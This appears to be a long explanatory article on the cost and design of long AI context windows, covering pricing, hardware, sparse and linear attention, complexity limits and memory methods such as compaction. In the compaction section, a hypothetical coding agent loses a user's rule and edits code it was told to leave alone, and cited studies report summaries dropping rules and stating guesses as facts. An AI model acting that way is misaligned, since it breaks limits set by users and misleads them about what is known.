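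The length at which surcharges begin is more informative. Google set it at 128,000 tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024 and at 200,000 for its later models, and OpenAI now sets it at 272,000. In March 2026, Anthropic dropped its surcharge for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, making the rate the same across the full million tokens. This suggests that a million tokens is not close to the limit of what providers can afford.

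Anthropic might have done this because its costs had fallen, because few customers fill the context window, or because it wanted to take business from OpenAI and Google. A flat price spreads the cost of the longest requests across all customers, so it can be profitable even if those requests lose money. We can't tell from list prices which explanation is right, nor can we learn the provider's profit margin, the design of the model or how many users share a chip.

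Discounts for cached input are somewhat better evidence. OpenAI charges $1 per million tokens instead of $10 for repeated text that it still has cached. Assuming it doesn't sell cached input at a loss, reusing a stored cache costs it at most a tenth of what it charges to read the text afresh. When Google introduced caching for Gemini in 2024, it discounted cached input by only half and charged $4.50 an hour to store a million tokens. That storage fee was about a third of the $13 an hour that a million-token Llama cache would cost in rented H100s, so Google probably had a smaller cache, cheaper memory or both.

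Even with the discount, an agent that works in many steps can be expensive to run, because the customer pays for its whole history at each step. Suppose an agent using Astra adds 1,000 tokens per step until it reaches 920,000. Storing the new tokens costs about $20 in total, and rereading the earlier ones at every step costs about $810, excluding output charges. If the agent stopped at 460,000 tokens, the rereading would cost about $174. Doubling the length multiplies the rereading cost by 4.6, partly because more of the work falls above the surcharge threshold. The customer's costs therefore grow superlinearly with length, even though the price of a cached token hardly depends on it.

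The large laboratories don't sell windows much longer than a million tokens, so these prices don't cover them. The best evidence about the cost of longer windows is Google DeepMind's decision to hold back the 10-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Epoch AI attributes to high costs. For a dense model like Llama 405B, a 10-million-token context takes 5.2 TB of memory and 85 times the prefill computation of a million tokens. Google hasn't published these figures for Gemini.

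Google designs its own chips and can link large numbers of them, so it could probably have fitted the cache into one system. Its difficulty was more likely finding enough customers who would pay for 10-million-token prompts. At the $7 per million tokens that Google charged for long inputs in 2024, one such prompt would have cost $70 before any further surcharge. The case supports both Amodei's claim that much longer windows are technically possible and Pope's view that the price keeps them off the market. However, it is over two years old, and the cost of running models has changed a lot since.

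### How far hardware could take windows by 2028

If the model's design and the number of users per system stayed fixed, hardware alone could lengthen the context window in proportion to the system's memory. A million-token window on the Vera Rubin rack, which has 20.7 TB, could grow to about 7 million tokens on a Kyber rack if Nvidia delivers the memory it announced, or to about 1.3 million with the smallest memory it has reportedly tested. If Nvidia had to use that smallest version in a 72-package rack like today's, the window would have to shrink below a million tokens.

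Users would also have to pay more. The Kyber rack has twice as many packages as the current one, so memory per package rises at most 3.5-fold, and the new packages will probably cost more. Memory prices are rising as well, so hardware alone is unlikely to provide more than two or three times today's window at the same price per user by 2028, and it may provide no increase.

Work that depends on reading new material quickly would gain even less from cheaper chips. Once attention accounts for most of the computation, four times as much computation per dollar only doubles the context length a user can afford. Ten times as much would raise the affordable length for a dense model like Llama 405B from a million tokens to about 3.4 million.

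At the long-run average of 2.5-fold growth a year, context windows would be about six times as long in September 2028 as in September 2026. Better hardware could support that only if Nvidia keeps to its original plan and customers accept higher prices. Growth of 30-fold a year would make windows 900 times as long by then, far more than the hardware in any version of Nvidia's roadmap could support.

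A single 44-million-token context would be possible in 2028 even on the smallest Kyber rack in the table, but it would take up most of the machine. Some customers might pay for that, such as an AI company running its own research agents. For ordinary office work, $570 an hour in rented memory is far more than most employees cost. To compete on cost, a model would need to store perhaps a tenth as much per token.

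## Model designs that make long context cheaper

Most of the memory and computation figures so far come from Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model with dense attention in every layer. Newer designs need far less of both for the same text. The Chinese company DeepSeek states in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its latest models need about 2% of the cache of a common dense design at a million tokens. In nearly all of these designs, though, the computation needed to read a text still grows with the square of its length once the text is long enough. The exceptions either can't look up every earlier token or rely on a method that the developer hasn't published.

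### FlashAttention

With FlashAttention, the standard way of running dense attention, memory use grows linearly with context length, but computation does not. A simple attention program instead writes the full table of query-key scores to the chip's main memory and then reads it back. For 128,000 tokens, the table has about 16 billion entries, or 33 GB per attention head at two bytes each.

FlashAttention works through the table in blocks small enough for the fast memory inside the processor. For each query, it keeps running totals of the attention weights and of the values multiplied by their weights. Suppose the first block has weights of 1 and 3 for values of 10 and 20, so the totals are 4 and 70. A second block, with a weight of 4 for a value of 30, raises them to 8 and 190. Dividing 190 by 8 gives 23.75, the same result the full table would give, so the method loses no accuracy.

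But the program still compares every query with every earlier key. Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues at Subquadratic, the startup behind SubQ, note in *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report* that the number of operations stays quadratic. In the company's *How SSA Makes Long Context Practical* (2026), FlashAttention-2 takes 0.32 seconds at 128,000 tokens and 21.4 seconds at a million. That is 67 times as long for eight times the text, close to the 64 times expected from quadratic growth.

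### Smaller caches

Llama 405B saves cache space with grouped-query attention, in which 16 query heads share each set of keys and values. The 16 heads can still use different queries, but they compare them against the same keys, which can reduce quality somewhat. The number of comparisons stays the same.

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, goes further. Each layer stores one short list of numbers per token, from which the model can work out the keys and values for every head. In DeepSeek-V3, the list has 576 numbers. With 61 layers and two bytes per number, the cache takes

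61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token

or about 70 KB, compared with 516 KB for Llama 405B. A million tokens then take 70 GB instead of 516 GB, little enough to fit on a single H100 if the weights are elsewhere.

In exchange, the model has to compress the keys and values of 128 heads into 576 numbers, and it does more arithmetic for each byte it reads. The extra arithmetic adds almost no time during decoding, because the chips would otherwise be waiting for memory. Prefill doesn't benefit in the same way because, as Ramirez and colleagues point out, latent attention leaves the quadratic work of reading a long input unchanged. Both methods make the cache grow more slowly, but still in proportion to length.

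### Sliding windows and linear attention

In a sliding-window layer, each token attends only to the most recent tokens, say the last 1,000. The layer's cache stops growing at 1,000 entries, and its attention computation grows linearly with context length. Google's Gemma models use such layers. However, a token can't attend directly to anything outside the window, however relevant it is. Older information can still reach it through successive layers, but only if the tokens in between carry that information forward.

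Linear attention keeps a summary of the whole text instead of a window. Dense attention passes each query-key score through an exponential function before it weights the values. Without the exponential, the sum can take a different form:

Σ (*q* · *k*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ = (Σ *v*ᵢ*k*ᵢᵀ) *q*

The bracket on the right doesn't contain the query, so the model can add each token to it and then discard that token's key and value. If each key and each value has 128 numbers, the bracket is a 128 × 128 table, or 16,384 numbers per head, whether the text has a thousand tokens or a million.

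A table of this size can hold at most 128 key-value pairs without interference. Beyond that, looking up one key also brings back traces of others. Newer versions reduce this interference in two ways. Before storing a new value for a key, they subtract what the table currently returns for it, so that the new value replaces the old one. They also let old entries fade. State space models such as Mamba work in much the same way. Ramirez and colleagues describe this whole family as good at summarizing but weak at reproducing exact details from much earlier in the context.

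Developers therefore usually mix linear layers with full attention. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next both have three linear layers for every full one. Moonshot reported that Kimi Linear uses up to 75% less cache and decodes up to six times as fast at a million tokens. The 75% follows from the ratio, since only a quarter of the layers keep a growing cache. Alibaba reported that Qwen3-Next has about ten times the throughput of its older Qwen3-32B on contexts above 32,000 tokens. But much of that gain comes from using fewer parameters per token, about 3 billion compared with 32 billion in the older model, rather than from the change in attention.

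With one full-attention layer in four, a hybrid model's attention work at great lengths approaches a quarter of the dense model's and stays there. Ramirez and colleagues are right that both still grow quadratically. But that means the ratio between them settles at a constant, which contradicts their claim that the hybrid's advantage eventually shrinks back toward the dense baseline.

### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

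MiniMax, another Chinese developer, combined linear and full attention in its M1 model but dropped this hybrid design for M2, which came out in late 2025 and has full attention in every layer. LMSYS's *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives the MiniMax team's reasons for the change.

The main one was quality. In small experiments, hybrids matched full attention on standard benchmarks. Larger hybrids were clearly worse at multi-step reasoning, a weakness those benchmarks had not revealed. The team could design new tests for each weakness it found, but it couldn't be sure those tests would predict performance at the next size up. Running harder tests on enough models to get a clear answer also used much of the computation the new design was meant to save.

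Linear attention was also harder to run efficiently. In theory, it should need less compute than full attention once the context reaches a few thousand tokens, but many versions are limited by memory bandwidth, even during training. They are also more sensitive to rounding, so providers can't store their state in as few bits. Providers also rely on reusing the cache of a repeated prompt and on speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. Linear attention didn't yet work well with either technique.

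MiniMax also tried mixing full attention with sliding windows while developing M2. It varied the ratio of the two, the arrangement of the layers and the treatment of token positions, and trained some versions on hundreds of billions of tokens or more. All of them did very badly on agent tasks and complex long-context tests.

This evidence is useful because MiniMax had invested in efficient attention and had reason to want it to work. But it is incomplete, since LMSYS gives no scores and the sliding-window versions came from continued training. The failure may partly reflect the difficulty of converting a model that had already learned to use full attention. Other developers have continued to release hybrids. For example, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super combines Mamba layers with attention and has a million-token window, according to *Nvidia’s Open Salvo, OpenAI’s Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices*.

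MiniMax's experience is also a reason for caution about the designs below. Their developers mostly report retrieval scores, but a model can be nearly perfect at one-step lookups and much worse at tasks that take several steps in sequence, as Opus 4.6 was.

### DeepSeek's lightning indexer

Sparse attention keeps the full record of the text but reads only part of it for each new token. The difficulty is choosing which part. DeepSeek's models use a small extra component called the lightning indexer (no relation to MiniMax's Lightning Attention). In V4, it works as follows:

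1. **Compress.** The model merges the keys and values of every *m* neighboring tokens into one entry, using learned weights. Adjacent entries overlap, so each draws on 2*m* tokens. The model also makes a much smaller index key for each entry.
2. **Form index queries.** For the current token *t*, the model computes several short index queries *q*, each with a weight *w*.
3. **Score every entry.** The indexer compares the index queries with the index key *K* of each earlier entry *s*, sets negative matches to zero and adds up the rest: *I*ₜ,ₛ = Σₕ *w*ₜ,ₕ · max(0, *q*ₜ,ₕ · *K*ₛ).
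4. **Select.** It keeps the *k* entries with the highest scores.
5. **Attend.** Ordinary attention runs over those *k* entries, plus the uncompressed entries of the most recent tokens.

The recent tokens need separate treatment because a token can't attend to its own unfinished block, and because nearby text usually matters most. The earlier V3.2 model has no merging step and keeps one index key per token.

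Suppose *m* is 4, *k* is 512 and the input has a million tokens. For the last token, the indexer scores 250,000 entries and keeps 512, so attention reads 512 entries instead of a million. Over the whole input, the indexer computes about *n*²/2*m* = 125 billion scores per layer for each index query. Doubling the input to two million tokens raises this to 500 billion but only doubles the work of attending to the selected entries. The work of selection grows quadratically with input length, but each score takes little compute because the index keys are short, the numbers have four bits, and there are no values to add up.

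Ramirez and colleagues calculated both parts for a design like V3.2, which reads 2,048 selected tokens at a time. The table gives their results in units of 10¹⁵ operations per layer. The dense column is an added estimate that assumes dense attention takes the same number of operations per token read.

| Input (tokens) | Dense attention | Scoring by the indexer | Attention to selected tokens | Saving |
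|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 2.3 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 10-fold |
| 1 million | 145 | 9.1 | 0.57 | 15-fold |
| 4 million | 2,330 | 145 | 2.3 | 16-fold |
| 12 million | 20,950 | 1,299 | 6.8 | 16-fold |

Scoring overtakes attention at about 52,000 tokens and takes 190 times as much compute at 12 million. The total is still far below what dense attention would need at every length in the table, though Subquadratic, which competes with DeepSeek, presents the growth in scoring as a serious flaw. The saving stops growing at about 16-fold, because both totals are then quadratic and differ only by a constant factor. The real limit is probably lower, since DeepSeek's design allows a form of dense attention that needs less compute during prefill.

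### What DeepSeek reports for V4

V4 alternates indexed layers with layers that compress the text much more heavily and then read all of the compressed version. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), which tests the smaller model, V4-Flash, lists 21 layers that select 512 entries and 20 that read a cache compressed 128 to 1. In the second kind, a million tokens become about 7,800 entries. Because every token reads all of these entries, the number of comparisons still grows quadratically with the length of the text, but it is 1/128 of the number needed without compression.

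DeepSeek compares V4 with V3.2, which already had sparse attention. At a million tokens, the larger model, V4-Pro, needs 27% of V3.2's computation per generated token and 10% of its cache. V4-Flash needs 10% and 7%. The 2% figure for the cache is relative to a dense model with eight KV heads of size 128 and 16-bit numbers, the layout of Llama 405B. For a model with as many layers as Llama, a million-token cache would shrink from 516 GB to about 10 GB.

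These are DeepSeek's own estimates, but it has published the weights and code, and other researchers have run the model, so a large exaggeration would be easy to expose. Attention design explains only part of the difference from Llama, because V4 also stores most of each cache entry in 8-bit form, which nearly halves the cache compared with using 16 bits throughout.

V4 doesn't keep an exact record of older text. Beyond the most recent tokens, it stores only blends of several tokens, and its heavily compressed layers blend 128 at a time. This compression also complicates the software. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) explains that a compressed entry is valid only for the exact text that produced it. When the main model rejects a drafted token, a program therefore can't always just delete that token's entry, as it could with an ordinary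 cache.

It isn't clear how much the compression reduces accuracy. DeepSeek says V4-Pro beats Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests with a million tokens, but Gemini is a weak baseline, given that Subquadratic lists it at 26.3% on MRCR, not far above chance. DeepSeek puts V4-Pro about three to six months behind the best models on general reasoning, and nobody has separated the effect of its attention design from the other differences between the models.

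### SubQ's claim of linear selection

Subquadratic says it has removed the remaining quadratic step. Its method, Subquadratic Sparse Attention (SSA), also selects earlier tokens by their content, but the company claims that selection time grows linearly with length. A linear selector would lower the exponent on length, so SSA's advantage over dense attention would keep growing with length instead of stopping at 16-fold.

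Such a selector is possible in principle. Suppose a program sorts a million keys into 1,000 groups of 1,000 and gives each group a representative. The selector can then compare a query with the 1,000 representatives first and with the 1,000 keys in the best group afterward, which takes 2,000 comparisons instead of a million. More levels of grouping reduce the number further. *Recursive Sparse Attention* (November 2026) claims "logarithmic cost" in its subtitle. However, grouping can miss the one relevant key if its group's representative looks irrelevant.

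Whether SSA does anything like this is unknown. Ramirez and colleagues state that the mechanism is "outside the scope of this report". They do say that the team took an existing open-weight model, replaced its dense attention with SSA and trained it further on texts of up to two million tokens. An article from The New Stack, which SoylentNews reposted, says the company isn't releasing the weights, so outsiders can't examine the selection step.

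The company has published a table in which SSA reduces attention operations 2.1-fold at 32,000 tokens, 8-fold at 128,000 and 64.5-fold at a million. These figures all fit the assumption that each token attends to about 8,192 earlier ones and that choosing them takes almost no computation. In a text of about a million tokens, the average token has 524,000 predecessors, which is 64 times 8,192. The same assumption gives the 0.13% of token pairs that the report cites for 12 million tokens. The table therefore shows what SSA would save if selection took almost no computation, but it isn't evidence that selection takes so little.

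The timings are better evidence. In May, Subquadratic reported that SSA took 46.5 milliseconds at 128,000 tokens and 381 milliseconds at a million, or 8.2 times as long for eight times the text. The company ran these tests itself and doesn't say whether the timings include selection. The web page that reports them also gives two different figures for the speedup over dense attention at a million tokens, 56.2-fold and 52.2-fold.

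Both figures apply only to attention. In a model with the proportions of Llama 405B, attention accounts for 84% of the computation needed to read a million tokens. Cutting attention's computation 64-fold would reduce the total by less than sixfold, because the computation with the model's parameters would remain.

Independent testing has covered the model's results more than its mechanism. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) says that Appen, an AI data and testing firm, verified the company's benchmark results. The Next Web reported that independent tests backed up much of a claim that had drawn comparisons with Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing company. The model is therefore probably not fake, but a model can also score well on a benchmark with a quadratic selector that needs little compute, like DeepSeek's.

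#### Snap and Savant

The company has since released two commercial models. Snap, available since October 2026, makes simple decisions for agents, such as which tool to use or which file to open. Its window of 384,000 tokens is shorter than those of current flagship models, and Subquadratic charges $0.04 per million tokens.

Savant, a general language model, followed on 2 December with a window of four million tokens. This is four times the length the large laboratories offer, but a third of the 12 million the company announced in May. In an interview for *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents* (Dotson, 2026), Whedon said he wanted customers to get used to very long windows first. Rounding errors may be another reason. According to the technical report, they became a practical problem at around eight million tokens.

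Subquadratic charges $0.10 per million input tokens for Savant and $0.50 per million output tokens. Filling Savant's whole context window costs 40 cents, compared with $18.44 for the longest input that GPT-6 Astra accepts. Astra is a much stronger model, so smaller models are a fairer comparison. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna costs $0.20 per million input tokens, and Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 costs $0.50. A startup may sell below cost to win customers, so the price is only weak evidence of what the design costs to run.

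Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that Savant scores 84.5% on a test of reasoning across several documents, slightly above Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, and 66.4% on a programming test, below Sonnet's 71.0%. It also reports a score of 92.6% on RULER at four million tokens, but there is no other result to compare this with. These are the company's own results. If they hold up, Savant has avoided the obvious failures that MiniMax saw in its experiments.

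According to the same announcement, Savant takes 10.28 seconds to produce its first token after a million tokens of input and 45.00 seconds after four million, or 4.4 times as long for four times the text. For the same increase, a dense model with the proportions of Llama 405B would need about 14 times as many operations. Savant's timings are consistent with a small quadratic part, which would account for about a tenth of the total at four million tokens and more than a quarter at 12 million. With a purely linear method, the time per token should not rise, apart from the effects of measurement error and fixed overheads.

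Subquadratic says that Savant does the same amount of computation per token at any text length, but another published figure is harder to reconcile with this claim. If the claim is true, Savant's advantage over dense attention could at most double when the text doubles in length. The chart on the company's product page shows the advantage more than doubling, from 114-fold at one million tokens to 266-fold at two million. Either the settings differ between lengths or one of the numbers is wrong.

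Savant is now on general sale, so anyone can time it at different context lengths. This would test the claim better than anything published so far, although the provider's hardware and scheduling would also affect the timings.

### What the theory rules out

Computer scientists have also asked whether any method could compute attention in subquadratic time, which grows more slowly than the square of the context length. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* (Dubach, 2026) says mathematical proofs now show that quadratic scaling is a structural property of the transformer, but the actual results are narrower than that.

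*Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (Alman and Song, 2023) shows that how quickly attention can be approximated depends on how large the numbers in the queries and keys are. The paper considers computing attention to within a small error for *n* tokens, with heads whose size grows like log *n*. If the numbers stay well below √(log *n*), a program can do this in nearly linear time. If they reach that size, no program can do it in time *n*²⁻ᵉ for any fixed *e* above zero, unless the strong exponential time hypothesis is false. This widely believed conjecture is roughly that large logic puzzles can't be solved much faster than by trying every combination.

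When the numbers are small, attention spreads almost evenly over the text, so a summary of the text is good enough. When they are large, a query can put nearly all its attention on one token anywhere in the text, and finding that token for every query requires checking nearly every query-token pair in the worst case.

The theorem leaves three ways to reduce the computation. It concerns the worst possible input, while a trained model may produce queries and keys with patterns that a program can exploit. It does not limit constant-factor savings, so it allows DeepSeek's saving and much larger ones. It also applies only to computing attention, so a different kind of model might do the same useful work without attention.

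Alman and Yu addressed the last possibility in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (2024). They showed that a transformer can find the most similar pair among many documents, but that under the same kind of conjecture no subquadratic program can, whatever its design. If SSA really is linear from end to end, a model that uses it must fail at this task on some inputs where a dense model could succeed.

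How much that matters depends on the task. An editor checking 10,000 reports for duplicates has to consider about 50 million pairs, while an editor looking for one clause needs to go through the reports only once. Most tasks in the long-context tests are more like the search for a clause. A model can also write out intermediate steps or call an ordinary program to make the comparisons, although the total work then grows again.

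#### How much a model has to store

A separate result concerns memory. Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, asked how much of the first half of a text a model needs to remember in order to predict the second half. They measured this with mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one half reduces uncertainty about the other. Using Llama 405B and other models to estimate probabilities in old books and Wikipedia articles, they found that it grows as a power of the length:

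*I* ∼ *L*^β, with β between 0 and 1

From this they derived the L²M condition, which is that the state in which a model stores the past must grow at least as fast as *L*^β for it to model long texts well. A KV cache meets the condition because it grows in proportion to *L*. Linear attention doesn't, because its table has a fixed size, so a developer would have to keep building larger models to handle longer texts. *Limitations and Comparisons of Attention Mechanisms* (Ye, 2026) collects related theorems. For one task, full attention needs resources that grow only with a power of log *n*, while linear attention needs at least *n* log *n*, even if it can write out intermediate steps.

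The condition also suggests that a full cache may store more than necessary. If β is 0.5, as an early study of short texts found, then 100 times as much text requires only ten times the state. If β is 0.95, as a later study estimated, it requires about 79 times the state. Chen and colleagues think the later study probably overestimated β and that their own method underestimates it, so the true value is uncertain. Their measurements also cover only thousands of tokens of ordinary prose. A record of someone's work may have different statistics, and a user may ask for an exact number that nothing else in the text helps predict.

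### What the savings buy

The published designs that let a model look up any earlier part of a text change resource use by a constant factor but leave the exponent of its growth with context length the same. Sliding windows and linear attention change the exponent, but developers have had to put full attention back into some layers to recover lost capability. SSA may be an exception, based on the company's timings.

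A constant-factor reduction in memory extends context further than the same reduction in computation. Because a cache grows linearly with context length, a model that stores a fiftieth as much per token can hold fifty times as many tokens in the same space. The computation for prefill attention grows quadratically, so a 16-fold reduction allows only four times as much text for the same amount of computation.

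For an AI worker that builds up its context slowly, memory is the larger expense. Holding the 44 million tokens in Nesov's scenario of three years in a job would cost about $570 an hour with Llama's cache. A cache 2% as large would reduce that to about $11 an hour, less than many employees earn. This would remove most of the cost objection to Nesov's forecast, if the model still worked well at that length. DeepSeek built V4 for one million tokens, and nobody has published a test of it near 44 million.

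V4's window also complicates Pope's inference that windows stopped growing because rereading the KV cache costs too much. DeepSeek cut the size of that cache by an order of magnitude between V3.2 and V4, but V4's window is still a million tokens, the same as everyone else's. Windows may have stopped growing because training at greater lengths is too expensive, accuracy falls too far, or customers don't want more. Dotson quotes some evidence for the last explanation: the companies that Subquadratic works with typically use only 100,000 to 200,000 tokens, even with models that accept a million.

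A fiftyfold reduction in memory is enough for a little over four years of growth at the long-run average of 2.5-fold a year, or about 14 months at Epoch AI's rate of 30-fold a year. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may already use similar designs. If so, their million-token windows already depend on part of this reduction, and less of it is left for future growth.

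## Memory kept outside the window

An agent's memory can keep growing while its window stays fixed, as long as the agent never needs all of that memory at once. Disk space is cheap, so software can store far more text than a window holds. But the model computes only with its weights and whatever is in its window, so the system needs a way to select which stored text goes back in. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) treats sliding windows, retrieval, compaction and recursion as different rules for turning the full history into the model's next input.

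Each method is a loop of writing, storing, selecting and reloading:

| Method | Write | Store | Select | Reload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction | The model summarizes a nearly full window | In the next window | The model chooses while it writes the summary | The whole summary opens the next window |
| Notes and files | The model writes notes as it works | On disk | The model picks a file to open | The file's text enters the window |
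| Retrieval | Software saves messages or documents verbatim | In a searchable index | A search ranks the passages | The best matches enter the window |
| Recursive language model | Software saves the whole input verbatim | In a running program | The model writes code that cuts up the input | Each piece goes to a separate model call, which returns an answer |
| Test-time training | Further training on the text changes some weights | In the weights | Training favors whatever helps to predict the next token | Nothing to reload |

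### Two compactions in one coding session

Suppose a coding agent has a window of 200,000 tokens and compacts at 180,000. These token counts are invented, but coding agents usually compact at 90–95% of the window, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). A user asks the agent to speed up an online shop's checkout and to leave the tax code alone, because another team is changing it.

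| Moment | Standing instructions | Request or summary | New work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first compaction | 10,000 | 2,000 | 168,000 | 180,000 |
| After it | 10,000 | 6,000 | 0 | 16,000 |
| Before the second compaction | 10,000 | 6,000 | 164,000 | 180,000 |
| After it | 10,000 | 6,000 | 0 | 16,000 |

At first, the agent reads files, runs tests and edits code. It tries caching prices but gives up because customers with discount codes then see wrong totals. At 180,000 tokens, the software asks the model for a summary, clears the window and continues from the summary. The summary lists the goal, the changed files, a failing test and the rule about the tax code. It also records that caching prices didn't work, but not why.

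At the second compaction, the model summarizes its own summary together with 164,000 tokens of new work. If it divided the new summary in proportion to the length of the text it covers, about 210 of the 6,000 tokens would cover everything before the first compaction. The tax code hasn't come up for hours, so the new summary leaves out both the rule and the failed cache. The agent then notices that price lookups are slow, builds the cache again and edits the tax code to fit.

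The agent can still reread its code on disk, but the user's rule existed only in the conversation. Some systems would have kept it. In *AutoCompact* (2026), the agent chooses when to compact, for example after finding the cause of a bug, and the original task stays in the window unchanged. This protects rules in the opening request, but not rules the user adds later.

### How much summaries lose

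Salle and colleagues measured this kind of loss in long runs by frontier models. In one benchmark, an agent had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating. The rules appeared once, in the opening message. The summary instructions explicitly called for constraints, but the first summary still dropped an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Part of this rise may come from the mix of models, since some compact more often than others. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51.

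GPT-5.4 did about as well when it compacted more than 15 times per run as when it compacted at most twice, and Opus 4.6 was similarly unaffected by earlier compaction. Only GPT-5.3-Codex clearly got worse, falling from about 0.60 to 0.38 on a test of reproducing research papers. Salle and colleagues attribute the generally small effect to the benchmarks, which have a fixed goal and leave the agent's progress on disk, where the agent can recover most of what a summary omits. They ran only a few tasks per benchmark, twice for each setting.

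Real users keep adding instructions, so the team also examined 44 recorded coding sessions. Of the 269 constraints that users had given, 81% survived the next summary. Summaries lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but about 36% of the instructions on how to work or what to leave alone. If every summary lost 36%, about a sixth of those instructions would remain after four summaries. Language models did the labeling, and a second model's labels gave an overall loss of 24.5% instead of 19%.

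Compaction harms other work more than programming. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They interrupted a successful run, had one of twelve models compact the history to a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue. The agent then succeeded 56.7% of the time on average, and 68.5% of the time when the best model, Claude Opus 5, wrote the summaries.

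| Agent's success rate after an interruption at | 25% of the run | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research, with a summary | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |
| Programming, with a summary | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |
| Programming, with neither history nor summary | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |

In programming tasks, the code preserves progress, so even an agent with no memory of the earlier work could often finish the job. Progress in research tasks consists of evidence and dead ends, and a summary can lose more as these accumulate. Failed runs repeated finished work 18 percentage points more often when a summary left out something critical. Some summaries also presented a guess as an established fact. This was more common in runs where the agent gave up early or answered wrongly than in runs where it ran out of steps.

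These figures probably overstate the damage in normal use. The agent got only as many steps as the original run had left, and even an agent with its full history might need more on another attempt. The programming histories were also short, averaging 8,800 tokens, so real software would not have needed to compact them.

### Notes and searchable history

An agent that saves the original text doesn't have to decide in advance what will matter, but it does have to find the right passage later. A retrieval program splits the stored text into passages, ranks them by shared words or similar meaning, and puts the best matches into the window. In the checkout example, an agent about to build a cache has a reason to search its history for "cache" but not for "tax".

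OpenAI now combines notes with search in Codex, its programming agent. At GPT-6 Astra's launch, OpenAI said that each compaction can leave out why a fix failed or how a component behaves. Astra can instead keep notes across context windows, so it doesn't have to compress the same details repeatedly. It can also search its earlier windows for a requirement or test result missing from its notes. *Experimental Context Management / Compaction in Codex*, a user's description on OpenAI's forum, adds that Codex keeps the active context within a token budget and can open a new window when needed. The feature was off by default at launch, but OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks.

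OpenAI's announcement doesn't compare the new method with ordinary compaction. Salle and colleagues tried something similar with older models. They saved the full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. On the paper-reproduction test, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did no better than with summaries alone, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. A complete record doesn't help much if the model doesn't consult it at the right times. Astra may be better at this, and its notes could indicate what to look for.

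OpenAI also offers notes that persist between sessions. Its documentation page *Memories* advises teams to keep mandatory rules in an instruction file or the project's documentation, and to treat the agent's memories only as a supplement. This is sensible given the losses above, because a rule that software reloads every time doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

*When Memories Get Good* describes a model with a million-token window that reserves half of it for the current task and fills the rest with notes. Ten tasks a day at 1,000 tokens of notes each would fill that space in 50 days. But a note can be a pointer to a longer document. If each pointer takes 20 tokens and leads to a 5,000-token document, half a million tokens of pointers give access to 125 million tokens, almost three times Nesov's estimate for three years in a job. With a search tool, the agent doesn't even need the full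 list of pointers in view, so its memory is limited by the quality of selection rather than by storage.

### Recursive language models

A recursive language model gives the model a way to work through an input that it never loads whole. Suppose a company has 1,000 customer questions and wants every pair of customers who both asked about delivery:

1. Software stores the questions as a variable in a running program. The main model sees only the length of the text, a short opening and instructions for reading more.
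2. The model writes code that splits the questions into 20 batches of 50.
3. For each batch, the code calls a language model with a fresh window and asks it to label every question.
4. The program stores the labels and compares all 499,500 possible pairs, which takes an ordinary computer a fraction of a second.
5. The program returns the list, which can be longer than anything the model could write in one go.

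Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) tested this in *Recursive Language Models*, using GPT-5 as the main model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the separate calls. GPT-5 has a window of 272,000 tokens. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Task | Input (tokens) | GPT-5 alone | With keyword search | With compaction | Coding agent, text in a file | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a codebase | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 22.0 | 58.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 |
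| Research across 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 51.0 | 70.5 | 94.0 | 91.3 |
| Counts over every line | 131,000 | 44.0 | 38.0 | 46.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 |
| Pairs of lines | 32,000 | 0.1 | 24.7 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 58.0 |

On the research questions, the recursive model handled inputs up to 40 times as long as GPT-5's window, at an average of $0.99 per question. Zhang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5-mini would cost $1.50 to $2.75 just to read that much text. But an ordinary coding agent with the documents in a file did slightly better, so this kind of lookup benefits from keeping the text outside the window and doesn't need recursion. To save money, Zhang and colleagues also used the much weaker GPT-5-nano to write the summaries for compaction, which put compaction at a disadvantage in these tests.

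The pairs task is the best evidence for recursion itself. Its input fills only an eighth of GPT-5's window, so a longer window would not have helped. GPT-5 couldn't work through all the combinations in one pass, and a summary removed the details it needed. When Zhang and colleagues let the separate calls make their own calls, up to three levels deep, the score rose to 76.

This depends on a model that can plan and program well. With recursion, the open model Qwen3-Coder scored only 23.1 on the pairs task, and deeper recursion often made results worse because programming errors spread through the calls. Costs also vary a lot, since a run that goes wrong can launch many unnecessary calls. But training on 1,000 examples from unrelated tasks improved a small model with 8 billion parameters by a median of 28% across the four tasks.

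### Writing the context into the weights

Test-time training doesn't save any text. In the version that Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, developed with NVIDIA, the model reads through a sliding window of 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it checks how well it predicted each next token and adjusts some of its weights to reduce the error:

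new weights = old weights − step size × average gradient of the error
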